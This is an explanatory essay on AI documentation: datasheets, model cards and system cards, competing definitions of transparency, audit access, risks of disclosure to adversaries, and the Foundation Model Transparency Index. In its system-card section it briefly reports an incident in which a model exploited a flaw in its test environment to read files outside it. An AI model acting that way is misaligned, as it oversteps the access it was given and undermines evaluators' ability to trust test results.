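# What counts as transparency in AI documentation, and when disclosure helps adversaries

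## AI documentation and three claims about transparency

AI documentation is a developer's or deployer's written account of an AI system's data, model, test results, known limits and intended uses. Its usual purpose is transparency, which almost no one opposes. The Partnership on AI, a consortium that publishes guidance on documentation, reports that 47 of the 50 statements of AI principles in one collection explicitly mention transparency. But people agree less about it than that figure suggests. A developer can publish a great deal that few readers can follow, or can explain a system clearly while leaving out what an outsider would need to check the explanation. Some of the people who design these documents also worry that a sufficiently detailed one would help someone attack or copy the system.

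### From datasheets to system cards

The main forms of AI documentation go back to 2018. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) opens with examples of AI failures, including three commercial programs that guessed gender from photographs and were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Gebru and colleagues traced many such failures to the data. Their remedy was modeled on electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for a dataset answers questions about the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses, distribution and upkeep. Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers, and they wanted people rather than software to fill them in because they hoped a dataset's creators would rethink some of their choices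 while answering. They also noted that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

A model card describes one trained model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one or two pages covering the model's type and version, intended and out-of-scope uses, performance measures, test and training data, and ethical considerations. Above all, they wanted separate test results for different groups of people and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure in one group. They cite a 1976 suit against General Motors, in which judges saw that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people in its factories, but missed that the secretaries were all white and the Black factory workers were all men. Mitchell and colleagues did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and they accepted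 that some developers would be unable to describe their training data in any detail.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) proposes documenting the whole service that a customer buys. A speech-translation service may chain together several models, and a system of safe parts can still be unsafe. The proposal is modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its own product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests. Arnold and colleagues recognized that a supplier may pick test conditions that favor its product, so they proposed defining each measure precisely enough for customers to repeat the test. This would avoid the "onerous requirement of third-party testing".

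Procope, Cheema and colleagues at Meta introduced system cards in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*. They designed them for products such as content rankings, in which many models use one another's outputs. Their system card opens with a diagram of the models and other components, including human reviewers, and links to a model card for each model. It can also show step by step how the system processes an example input, which the reader can then change.

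Documents with that name look quite different today. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now publish system cards that are mostly long reports of safety and capability tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, has a contents list that runs to page 210. It covers seven areas, from help with biological weapons to the possible welfare of the model itself, and includes some unflattering material, such as an incident in which the model exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. The card describes the training data in about a paragraph. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a company that tests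 models for deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, includes a section on threat modelling, which means setting out who might misuse a model and how.

The growth is partly because the older templates had no place for this material. The original guidance on model cards predates general-purpose models, and its section on ethical considerations gives no structure for reporting safety tests, according to *EvalCards* (2025). Short cards are still common, though. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public library of downloadable models, had some form of model card. The median length was 451 words for the site's most-downloaded models and 483 for its most-liked ones, according to *Learning From the Best* (2026).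 Cards this short may leave out test results altogether. *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), a review for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation in Washington, reports that fewer than 30% of public model cards contained any.

The Partnership on AI insists that documentation is also a process. To write a card, a team has to ask who its system is for and what could go wrong, and the answers may lead it to change the system even if no outsider ever reads them. A company can also document its systems without being transparent about them. It may keep thorough records and publish none of them, as Winecoff and Bogen note, and what it does publish may omit the most relevant parts. They reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 21 papers with evidence on how such frameworks work in practice, and found the evidence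 mixed. In one study of 23 practitioners, those who had a dataset's documentation were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting, but practitioners in both groups struggled to say what they would do about the problems.

### Access, audits and adversaries

People can learn about an AI system by reading about it or by working with it directly. Someone with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, roughly as a chatbot user does. White-box access adds the model's internal parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its behaviour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds a category called outside-the-box access, which covers things like code, training methods and the findings of internal tests. If a developer published everything, its documentation would contain much of this.

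*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of access and evidence in AI auditing, ranks these forms by strength. Black-box access to a trained model is the weakest. Stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, and it would do the same for a thief.

Ordinarily, an audit means that an independent party checks a system, or a claim about it, against evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a narrower definition for the leading developers, which requires deep and secure access to non-public information. Under this definition, an outsider who carefully reads all 210 pages of a system card has not conducted an audit.

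An adversary is anyone who would use information about a system to attack it, copy it, or get a result they should be denied. The term is broad enough to include a criminal who wants a chatbot's help with malware, a rival firm that wants to reproduce a model, and a loan applicant who learns which factors a scoring program uses and fills in the form accordingly.

### The Data Cards study

Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe in *Data Cards* how they developed a new kind of dataset documentation at Google. A Data Card is a structured summary of the facts people need about a dataset, arranged so that readers can start with an overview and then move to finer detail. The researchers also asked people what they thought transparency meant, and the answers are relevant to all kinds of documentation.

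The Data Cards work was a design project rather than an experiment. Over 24 months, the researchers worked with 12 teams on 22 Data Cards for datasets in production use. They showed drafts to an external focus group of nine people from fields such as law, policy, design and academia. The group filled in a questionnaire about their ideals of transparency, marked up the drafts on paper and discussed them. Inside the company, 30 experts from 16 teams spent three days on group exercises about their needs. They quickly gave examples of bad documentation but could not give any of excellent documentation.

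The researchers also surveyed 191 employees about information needs, not about the meaning of transparency. They used a method called MaxDiff, in which people pick the most and least important items from short lists, to rank the 31 themes in their template, such as a dataset's funding, sources and known biases. The ranking varied with the respondent's job and the type of data.

A card can prompt useful questions about a dataset, but a clear card may still be wrong. One team in the project had labelled people in photographs by apparent age, and its card recorded nearly 40% of the labels as "unknown". Internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. Their questions led the team to add a section explaining the figure by the size of the marked regions, 30% of which each took up less than 1% of the picture. Other teams saved time by copying a finished card for a similar dataset,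 but they also copied its errors.

Participants across the different strands of the work complained that documents meant to provide transparency were opaque, full of dense technical language that presumed a specialist reader. They described transparency as "subjective, audience-specific and contextual". In response, Pushkarna and colleagues adopted a working definition that they hoped would suit any field. It describes transparency as "a clear, easily understandable, and plain language explanation" of what a thing is, what it does and why. Elsewhere they treat transparency rather differently, as something people achieve over time by asking questions and getting answers. The episode of the unknown ages fits this second account better.

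They also list eight characteristics of transparency:

| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Balance opposites | Transparency involves trade-offs, such as disclosing information without making a system's creators unreasonably vulnerable |
| Increase in expectations | Whatever goes into a document will attract closer scrutiny |
| Availability and comfort | People want information within reach at several levels of detail, even if they never need it |
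| Requires checks and balances | Third parties must be able to evaluate a document and the way its authors made it, but too much transparency exposes a system to adversaries |
| Subjective interpretations | People define transparency in different ways |
| Trust enabler | Accessible and relevant information makes people more willing to take a risk on a dataset or product |
| Reduce knowledge asymmetries | People from different fields work better with a shared vocabulary and picture of the system |
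| Reflects human values | Transparency takes in assumptions and alternatives as well as facts, and reaches beyond technical matters |

The list mixes qualities of a good document, things readers want, and a predicted effect, "trust enabler." A misleading document could produce that effect just as well as an honest one.

Only the entry on checks and balances sets openness against security. In one sentence, Pushkarna and colleagues call for third-party evaluation and warn against "excessive transparency". They do not specify where excess begins or which kinds of information are dangerous, and they cite no incident or test to support the warning. The two parts of the entry conflict if the evaluator and the adversary have to read the same document, but the conflict shrinks, and may disappear, if the evaluator can see things that the public cannot.

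### Three claims

The study yields three claims that people often conflate: that transparency is subjective, that it depends on the audience, and that it conflicts with security. Although it was one project inside one company, the study is substantial by the standards of the field. Only eight of the 37 frameworks that Winecoff and Bogen reviewed came with empirical evidence to guide their design, use or evaluation. However, the researchers were studying their own product, mostly among colleagues, and they describe the case-study evidence for its benefits as "qualitative and anecdotal".

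Taken strictly, the claim of subjectivity is that whether a document is transparent depends only on each person's judgement. The study shows that participants said something like this, but Pushkarna and colleagues do not report how many. Disagreement over a definition is also weak evidence for the claim, since people disagree about which foods are healthy and a laboratory can still measure the sugar in them. The researchers themselves did not act as though individual judgement were all there was. They condensed more than 98 concepts that colleagues used to assess datasets and documents into five dimensions of a card's usefulness, and had reviewers rate cards on each dimension from "Poor" to "Outstanding" and give reasons. The reviewers found it easier to give practical feedback that way. The researchers do not say whether two reviewers tended to give the same card the same rating, which would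 be the most useful thing to know.

The claim that transparency depends on the audience has better support. The survey found that people in different jobs wanted different information, and Winecoff and Bogen, drawing on a much wider literature, concluded that no single form of documentation serves every group equally well. But the survey recorded what employees of a technology company said they needed and did not test what anyone understood. It included little about the public, because the cards were for readers with technical help at hand. This claim also does not imply the first one. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its nurses can tell from a model card that nobody tested the model on children. The answer may well differ between nurses and engineers, but there is an answer for each group, and the hospital could find it by giving them the card and asking.

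The study offers the least evidence on the conflict with security. No adversary took part, and the researchers report no attempt to attack a system using a Data Card. Because Data Cards describe datasets, even a successful attack would not have shown what an attacker gains from a description of a model or its safeguards. Procope and colleagues at Meta shared the Google researchers' concern and raised it about their own system cards, but both groups presented it as a risk to plan for, not as something they had measured.

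## Definitions of transparency: disclosure, understanding and openness to checking

People use "transparency" to mean several things, and whether it is subjective or helps adversaries depends partly on which they mean. *Artificial Intelligence* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), a survey of 84 sets of ethical guidelines from companies, governments, non-profit organisations and professional bodies, found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other principle.

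The figure overstates the agreement because Jobin and colleagues counted eight terms under one theme, including explainability, interpretability, communication and "showing". Guidelines could easily endorse transparency in this broad sense and still differ over what developers should reveal. Some asked for source code, and others for a system's limitations, the evidence for using it, the laws that apply to it or who is responsible for it. Calls for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while proposals for technical solutions came mainly from companies.

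Formal standards are not much more consistent. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compares seven standards, guidelines and laws against 24 criteria. At least two of the researchers rated each document, and a larger group settled disagreements. The paper concludes that no two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All seven linked transparency to training data and accepted that audiences have different needs. But only three clearly linked it to a model's weights, or internal parameters, and only four clearly named testers and auditors as an audience. Three did not clearly define transparency. Some of this variation is harmless, since a guide for engineers and a law would emphasise different things.

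Bell, Nov and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Think About the Stakeholders First!*, attribute part of the confusion to a split between professions. Their lists of policymakers' and technologists' terms overlap a good deal, and both include transparency, but accountability and traceability appear only on the policymakers' list, and explainability and interpretability only on the technologists'. Bell and colleagues add that policymakers prefer definitions that concern human thought and behaviour. They cite another study for this, and the claim closely resembles what Krafft and colleagues found in 2020 about how the two groups define AI, rather than transparency. The split is plausible, and the pattern in who calls for audits fits it, but neither result comes from asking the two groups what they mean by transparency.

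### Sorting the definitions

Definitions of transparency differ mainly in three ways. They differ in what should be transparent, which could be a dataset, a model, a whole product or the organisation behind it. They also differ in whether transparency means that someone releases information, that readers understand it, or that readers can check it. Finally, some definitions specify who the readers are and others don't.

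In practice, the most important question about a definition of transparency is whether it requires disclosure, understanding or checking. A developer can disclose information without anyone's help, but understanding also depends on the reader, and checking depends on evidence that the developer may prefer to keep private.

The broadest definition of transparency is in ABOUT ML, the Partnership on AI's guide to documenting machine learning. It covers all "efforts to increase explainability, interpretability or other acts of communication and disclosure". The wording comes from Jobin and colleagues, who used it to describe the mixed contents of their transparency category, which covered 73 documents. It is a sensible label for that category, but as a definition it excludes very little, because an effort counts even if nobody learns anything from it. The Partnership on AI accepts that the meaning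 of transparency is "highly contextual" and leaves each team to work out the details.

The international technical standard ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), defines transparency separately for systems and organisations. A system is transparent if relevant stakeholders can get appropriate information about it. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way. Only the definition for organisations requires the information to be understandable.

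A newer standard, ISO/IEC 12792, *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), deals only with transparency. It sorts what a developer might disclose into four levels: the system's context, the system itself, its models and its datasets. The context level includes labour practices and environmental effects. The introduction describes transparency as the "property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system", and treats better understanding as a benefit that access to this information makes possible. The published standard also has a clause on constraints on disclosure, which does not appear in the contents list of the 2024 draft.

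At a workshop on an early draft, run by the AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, participants proposed a stricter definition of transparency as the availability of "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". They acknowledged a difficulty with their proposal, since a "full" disclosure may not be understandable.

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), in *Transparency of AI Systems* by Müller, Lazar and Heck, defines transparency as the "provision of information about the entire life cycle" of a system and about its ecosystem, which includes the supply chain and details such as where the provider is based. The information should allow all stakeholders to assess the system for their own purposes, including people who never use the system but are affected by it. This definition requires more than releasing information, because irrelevant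 facts would not help anyone assess the system. It does not clearly require that outsiders be able to check whether the information is true.

**Understanding.** In a later chapter of ABOUT ML, the Partnership on AI gives a more demanding definition than the one about acts of disclosure. It describes transparency as "making the properties, purpose, and origin of a system clear and explicit" for users, practitioners and others whom the system affects. The Data Cards study also defines transparency in terms of understanding, with an emphasis on plain language. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026), a study of different groups' needs, defines it as making a system's inner workings understandable to stakeholders. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, under which people with no technical background must be able to understand how a system works and reaches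 its decisions. Few developers of large models could meet that standard, since their own engineers do not fully understand how the models work.

In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) propose that information about an AI system should ideally be user-appropriate, user-centered and honest. User-appropriate information is "understandable in content, style, and level of detail". User-centered information helps explain the behaviour that users see when they work with the system themselves. Honest information is "true, as comprehensive as necessary, and without intent to deceive". The aim is to let people decide for themselves whether to trust a system. The honesty requirement is a welcome addition, because many definitions of transparency do not mention whether the information is true.

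Definitions that require openness to checking are more common in the study of government than in the study of AI. *Shadows of Transparency* (2026), which is about freedom-of-information requests, defines transparency as "the availability of information about an actor that enables other actors to monitor" its performance or internal workings. This definition applies to organisations and excludes information that is no use for monitoring them.

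Recital 27 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability. The recital is part of the law's non-binding explanatory introduction and draws on guidelines that an EU expert group published in 2019. Traceability, roughly the ability to follow a result back to the data and steps that produced it, is the part of the definition closest to checking. Unusually, the recital also sets out what different groups should know. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, deployers should know its capabilities and limitations, and those affected by it should know their rights.

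Mei and colleagues collected seven definitions of transparency from different fields, and few of these include checking either. Six involve disclosure, and four of the six also require that readers can understand what is disclosed. Only the definition from reproducibility research requires enough information to reproduce a system's performance.

| Definition | What is transparent | What must happen | Readers |
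|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, on disclosure | Not specified | Someone tries to explain, communicate or disclose | None named |
| Partnership on AI, on clarity | A system's properties, purpose and origin | Readers get a clear account | Users, practitioners, others affected |
| ISO/IEC 22989, for systems | A system | Readers can get appropriate information | Relevant stakeholders |
| ISO/IEC 22989, for organisations | Activities and decisions | Readers get an understandable account | Relevant stakeholders |
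| ISO/IEC 12792 | A system | Readers receive relevant information | Stakeholders |
| EU AI Act, recital 27 | A system and its use | Traceability, explainability and notices | Deployers, people using or affected by the system |
| BSI (Müller and colleagues) | A system, its life cycle and its ecosystem | Readers get enough to assess the system | All stakeholders |
| Mei and colleagues | A system and its decisions | Readers understand honest information | Users and other stakeholders |
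| *Shadows of Transparency* | An organisation or other actor | Others can monitor it | Other actors |

### What transparency is not

Explainability and interpretability get confused with transparency and with each other. Explainability usually concerns the reasons for a system's outputs, such as why a program rejected a particular job applicant. Interpretability usually concerns how easily a person can follow the way a model works. Even specialists confuse the two. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) was corrected after publication because it had presented a well-known definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability. The paper also describes transparency as mainly the disclosure of technical properties, but then divides it into qualities such as "simulatability", which means that a person can follow each step from input to decision. Disclosure alone cannot guarantee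 simulatability, because a developer could publish every parameter of a large model and still no person could follow its steps.

ISO/IEC 22989 covers explainability and transparency in separate clauses, and a separate ISO/IEC specification (2025) covers explainability and interpretability. This separation is useful for documentation because a model card can report a program's error rates in detail without explaining a single decision. A program can also explain a decision fluently in a way that has little to do with how the decision was made. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) point out this danger in some of the tools for explaining AI in *Transparency as Answerability*.

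Open release means publishing the model itself, or its code or data, for others to download. This can help experts greatly but leave everyone else with no better understanding of the model. David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting, made a similar point about governments, distinguishing openness from transparency. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) report in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* that Heald argued an organisation can open up its documents and still not be transparent if it lacks "external receptors capable of processing the information made available". Heald called this kind of transparency nominal, and called transparency "effective" only when people can understand and use the information. Conversely, a company can tell customers what they need to know about a model without letting anyone download it.

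Auditability requires evidence and access, and publication is only one way to provide them. A company can also be auditable if it shows its test records to an independent auditor under a confidentiality agreement, though the public may learn nothing. A company with a well-written website may still be impossible to audit, perhaps because it never kept the records.

Accountability means that someone has to answer for what a system does and may face consequences. The Partnership on AI calls transparency a foundation for accountability, both inside a company and towards outsiders. InterPARES, a research project on records and archives, links the two more closely, defining transparency as the timely disclosure of activities and decisions, especially in support of accountability. But a company could be transparent without being accountable, for example if it disclosed that its hiring program discriminates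 and suffered no penalty. Jobin and colleagues counted accountability under responsibility, which appeared in 60 of their 84 documents.

### Three invented cases

The definitions are easier to understand when applied to examples, such as three hypothetical companies that sell programs for screening job applications.

- **Weights only.** The company lets anyone download the program's weights, but publishes no explanation of any kind.
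- **Clear summary.** The company publishes one page in plain language about what the program does, where its data came from and when it fails. Every sentence happens to be true, but nobody outside the company can see the evidence.
- **Specialist report.** The company publishes a complete report with its code, data and test results. Only machine-learning specialists can read it.

Some of the verdicts below depend on how one reads a vague word.

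| Definition | Weights only | Clear summary | Specialist report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI, on disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Partnership on AI, on clarity | No | Yes | No, clear only to some practitioners |
| ISO/IEC 22989, for systems | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 22989, for organisations | No | Partly, too short to be comprehensive | Only if the relevant readers are specialists |
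| ISO/IEC 12792 | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, recital 27 | No | No, nothing is traceable | Partly, applicants would not learn their rights |
| BSI (Müller and colleagues) | No | No, too little on the life cycle | Partly, only specialists could assess the program |
| Mei and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *Shadows of Transparency* | Partly, shows the program but not the company | No | Yes |

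The weights clearly meet only the Partnership on AI's disclosure definition, which is awkward for anyone who treats an open release as the height of transparency. They may or may not meet the two ISO/IEC definitions, which depend on what is "appropriate" and "relevant". An engineer might find the weights highly relevant, while a personnel manager would have no use for them. Such words allow one standard to cover everything from a spam filter to a medical device, but they also let a developer decide that an embarrassing fact is not relevant.

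The clear summary does surprisingly well, given that a dishonest company could publish the same kind of page. If every sentence in it were false, the page would no longer be transparent under the definition from Mei and colleagues, because it would not be honest. It is reasonable to ask developers to be honest, but a job applicant could not tell the false page from the true one and would have to trust the developer.

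Müller and colleagues have a similar worry about what they call "pseudo-transparency". Companies may market opaque systems as transparent, and consumers will misjudge those systems if nobody checks the label. Müller and colleagues suggest an official label with verifiable criteria.

The specialist report has the opposite weakness. Most job applicants could not understand it, so it fails the Partnership on AI's clarity definition. But an applicant could ask someone who does understand it, or a newspaper could hire an expert and publish the findings. *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (Larsson and Heintz, 2020) cites research by Kemper and Kolkman on the need for such a "critical audience". An expert could not supply the evidence missing from the summary, because that evidence is inside the company.

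If a company will publish only one of them, the full report is probably more valuable than the summary, because it contains evidence that the summary leaves out, and outsiders can write a clear summary of even a difficult report. This argument is weaker when no expert has the time or incentive to read the report, which must be true of many minor products, or when an applicant needs to know today whether to appeal. A company could publish both, but the full report is the document most likely to interest an adversary.

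### Seeing, knowing and controlling

The best-known critique of transparency as an ideal is "Seeing Without Knowing" (2018), by Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and society. They argue that people who can look inside a system may still not understand it, and that people who understand it may still be unable to hold it to account.

Disclosing information may not help people understand it. Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of an organisation that releases so much data, by accident or by design, that nobody can find the interesting parts. They also cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), in which people estimated apartment prices with help from a statistical model. Participants who could see the workings of a simple model were better at predicting what it would do, but they did not make better decisions and were worse at noticing when the model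 had made a large mistake. The researchers suspected that the extra information had overloaded them. The experiment covered one task and one kind of model, but it is direct evidence that seeing a model's workings can make its mistakes harder to notice.

What people learn may also go out of date. Ananny and Crawford criticized the transparency ideal for assuming that a system stays the same while people inspect it. Developers often update AI products, and a document describes the version they had when they wrote it.

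Knowing how a decision was made may not give someone the power to change it. A job applicant may learn that a program marked her down for a gap in her employment and still have no way to make the employer reconsider. The outcome also depends on choices made outside the program. The employer chose the threshold for rejection, and a busy recruiter may have followed the score without reading the application. Larsson and Heintz report that Ananny and Crawford therefore recommended looking across systems, at the people and institutions around the software.

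One way to answer the argument is to accept it and define transparency more strictly. Murray-Rust and colleagues propose "meaningful transparency", which has to be technically possible, connect to people's own lives and support the possibility of action. This describes well what citizens want from a public service, but it has an odd consequence as a definition. If a city closed its appeals office, its published account of its benefits software would become less transparent, even if the text stayed the same. It seems more natural to say that the account would be less useful but just as transparent.

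Brännström and colleagues probably give the best reply, although they present it as a general theory of transparency. They agree that transparency is not a property a system has by itself, and define it as a relation: a system is transparent to someone to the degree that "their legitimate questions are answerable from its structure". Legitimate questions come from a person's role, meaning their rights, duties and practical responsibilities. A job candidate may ask why she was rejected, a recruiter how the program produced its scores, and an auditor whether all candidates were treated equally.

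To apply the definition, one first draws the whole decision process as a network. Its points hold information, such as an application form or a score, and its links are the steps that pass that information on or transform it. A question is answerable if the network contains enough information to settle it, and answerable *for a given role* if the part of the network open to that role contains enough. So a system may contain the answer to a candidate's question and still not be transparent to her.

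The researchers tried this on an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was assessing before adopting it. They used interviews and participatory design to draw the network, which covered the municipality's decision process as well as the vendor's software. This largely meets the demand to look across systems. A vendor may know how its program calculates a score, while only the employer knows what its recruiters do with it, so neither could fully answer a rejected candidate alone.

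Brännström and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether people can understand the answers, so their reply does not show that seeing is the same as understanding. They argue that the information has to exist first, since nobody can truthfully explain a decision if the process kept no trace of the reasons. Nor do they claim that transparency gives people power. They quote the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who argues that people's other rights often determine what transparency has to include. Someone with a right to correct errors, for example, needs to see the errors. On this view, Ananny and Crawford were right that transparency is not enough for understanding or control, but that is no reason to give up on it. A candidate needs both information and a right of appeal, because either is of little use without the other.

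The theory is incomplete because someone still has to decide which questions are legitimate. If that depends on existing rights, people with few rights will have few legitimate questions, and a system could count as transparent to them even though they learn almost nothing about it. Legitimacy also depends on who is asking, but a published document gives every reader the same information. A rejected candidate may want to know how the program scores applications so that she can challenge a mistake, while another candidate may want the same information so that he can fake a better score.

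## Whether transparency is subjective: the dispute over scoring it

The participants in Google's Data Cards study called transparency subjective, and the number of competing definitions seems to bear them out. But "subjective" could mean any of three things here:

- People may use the word differently. Some formal definitions require only disclosure, while others require readers to understand what they get.
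- People may agree on what transparency consists of but weigh the parts differently. A researcher may care most about the training data, and a customer about how to complain.
- There may be no fact beyond what readers perceive. A model card would then be transparent to anyone who found it so, and nobody could be wrong about it.

Only the claim about perception would make measuring transparency pointless. People who define the word differently can state their definitions, and people who weigh its parts differently can publish their weights.

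### The argument from disagreement

The usual case for subjectivity starts from the fact that people disagree. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Informed people disagree about how transparent a given company or document is.
2. They go on disagreeing when they have the same information.
3. If there were a fact about how transparent something is, informed people with the same information would agree on it.
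4. So there is no such fact.

Premise 1 is plainly true. Premise 2 holds in many cases, though some disputes end when someone finds a missing document. Premise 3 is the weak one, because people with the same information may be answering different questions. If two people argue about which of two cities is bigger, one may be comparing populations and the other areas, and their disagreement is no reason to doubt either figure. Or they may be weighing the same facts differently, as people do when they argue about which city is best to live in.

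So the argument supports the claims about usage and weighting, but not the claim about perception. Supporting that claim would require people who share a definition, weights and evidence but still disagree in a way that no further checking could settle. People's aims may also differ less than their definitions do, since a 2026 survey of 400 people found broadly shared aims.

### A hundred yes-or-no questions

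The Foundation Model Transparency Index reduces transparency to a number, which other specialists have strongly disputed. A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, that people adapt to many tasks. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton first graded the companies that build such models in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023). Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2025) published the journal version, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

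The Foundation Model Transparency Index broke transparency down into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-two covered what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 covered the model, including its risks and test results; and 35 covered its release and use. Separate indicators covered whether the company discloses the wages of the people who label its data, the model's size, and how users can appeal a penalty.

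A company earned a point by stating the information in its own public documents or explicitly pointing to it there. Vague statements earned nothing. A company that said it did not do something, such as collect user feedback, generally earned the point too. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what companies reveal rather than how well they behave.

Two researchers scored each item separately and recorded their sources and reasons. The team then let the companies object. In 2023 all ten responded, and eight contested particular scores.

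The researchers chose yes-or-no scoring over a sliding scale partly to reduce subjectivity, but lost some precision. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported training its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported "about 1,500 processors", roughly 60% of them from Nvidia, and the vaguer answer did not lower its score.

Unlike the Data Cards researchers, the index team reported how often two scorers agreed. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) put agreement at 85.2% in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025, when the scorers differed on 138 of 1,300 items. Some of this agreement is chance, since first-round scores in 2025 averaged about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The actual rate was well above that, and the scorers settled the remaining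 cases by discussion.

Scorers given the same question and the same documents mostly reached the same answer, which is evidence against the claim about perception. But they all belonged to one team and had presumably learned to read the questions in similar ways, which weakens the evidence.

Missing information seems to have affected the scores about as much as differences of judgement did. In 2025 the scorers disagreed on about 11 items per company. After the companies replied with clarifications, corrections and new disclosures, the average score rose by nearly 10 points.

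### Why the average rose and fell

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who gathered the information | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | The index team | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | The companies | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 91 new or revised | The companies for 7, the index team for 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same questions as the 2023 index, so the questions cannot explain why scores rose. But in 2023 the team searched for public information itself, and in 2024 it asked companies to submit reports. This let companies earn points by disclosing information for the first time. They did so on an average of 16.6 indicators, so the public did learn more, largely because the team had asked for reports.

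The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the criteria also changed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an announcement from the university's AI institute, presents the fall as a decline in transparency, though it notes the change in criteria. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new indicators, made another 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and kept only nine as they were.

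Some of the new questions are stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other questions are easier. For example, a company has to name only its five largest data sources rather than all of them. It is hard to tell whether the new questions are stricter overall.

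The list of companies also changed, which probably explains most of the fall. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average published score fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49. The five companies that dropped out had scored above average in 2024, and losing them lowered the overall average by about three points. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 21.5, with xAI and Midjourney tied for last place on 14. Adding them lowered the overall average by another eight or nine points.

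The nine companies' scores also moved in different directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95, the highest score in the index's history, and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, rose from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral fell from 55 to 18. Without Mistral, the average fell by only a point or two.

How the team gathered information also affected the scores. Stanford CRFM's official results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write reports in 2025, down from 74% the year before. The team researched six of the others itself, including Anthropic and Mistral, which had written their own reports in 2024. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those the team researched averaged 25.

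Some of that gap probably comes from the reports themselves rather than from how open the companies otherwise are. Wan and colleagues identified six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use, which the team could find without a company's help. On these, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5, a much smaller gap.

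Still, some companies clearly disclosed less. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the amount of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. The fairest test would compare each company's scores on the nine unchanged indicators, but Wan and colleagues give examples of lost disclosures rather than totals, and nine indicators would be weak evidence anyway. It seems reasonable to conclude that several major developers became less transparent in 2025, but not that the typical developer became 17 points less transparent.

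As of early December 2026, the 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) is the journal version of the same paper.

### The critics

In October 2023, soon after the index first appeared, four researchers published a long critique of it. Lambert (2023) presented the critique with his own remarks in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, and EleutherAI, a group that develops open models, hosts a revised version. The critics argued that the index mostly measures how well a company documents a commercial product. They wrote that machine-learning researchers generally consider a project more transparent if it releases its data, model and evaluation procedures. A project that prioritized releasing these could score as low as 30.

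The critics' most striking example was OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored 48, the third-best result of the ten. Its technical report gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, as Bommasani and colleagues themselves pointed out. The critics wrote that, from the research community's perspective, GPT-4 should have scored 0.

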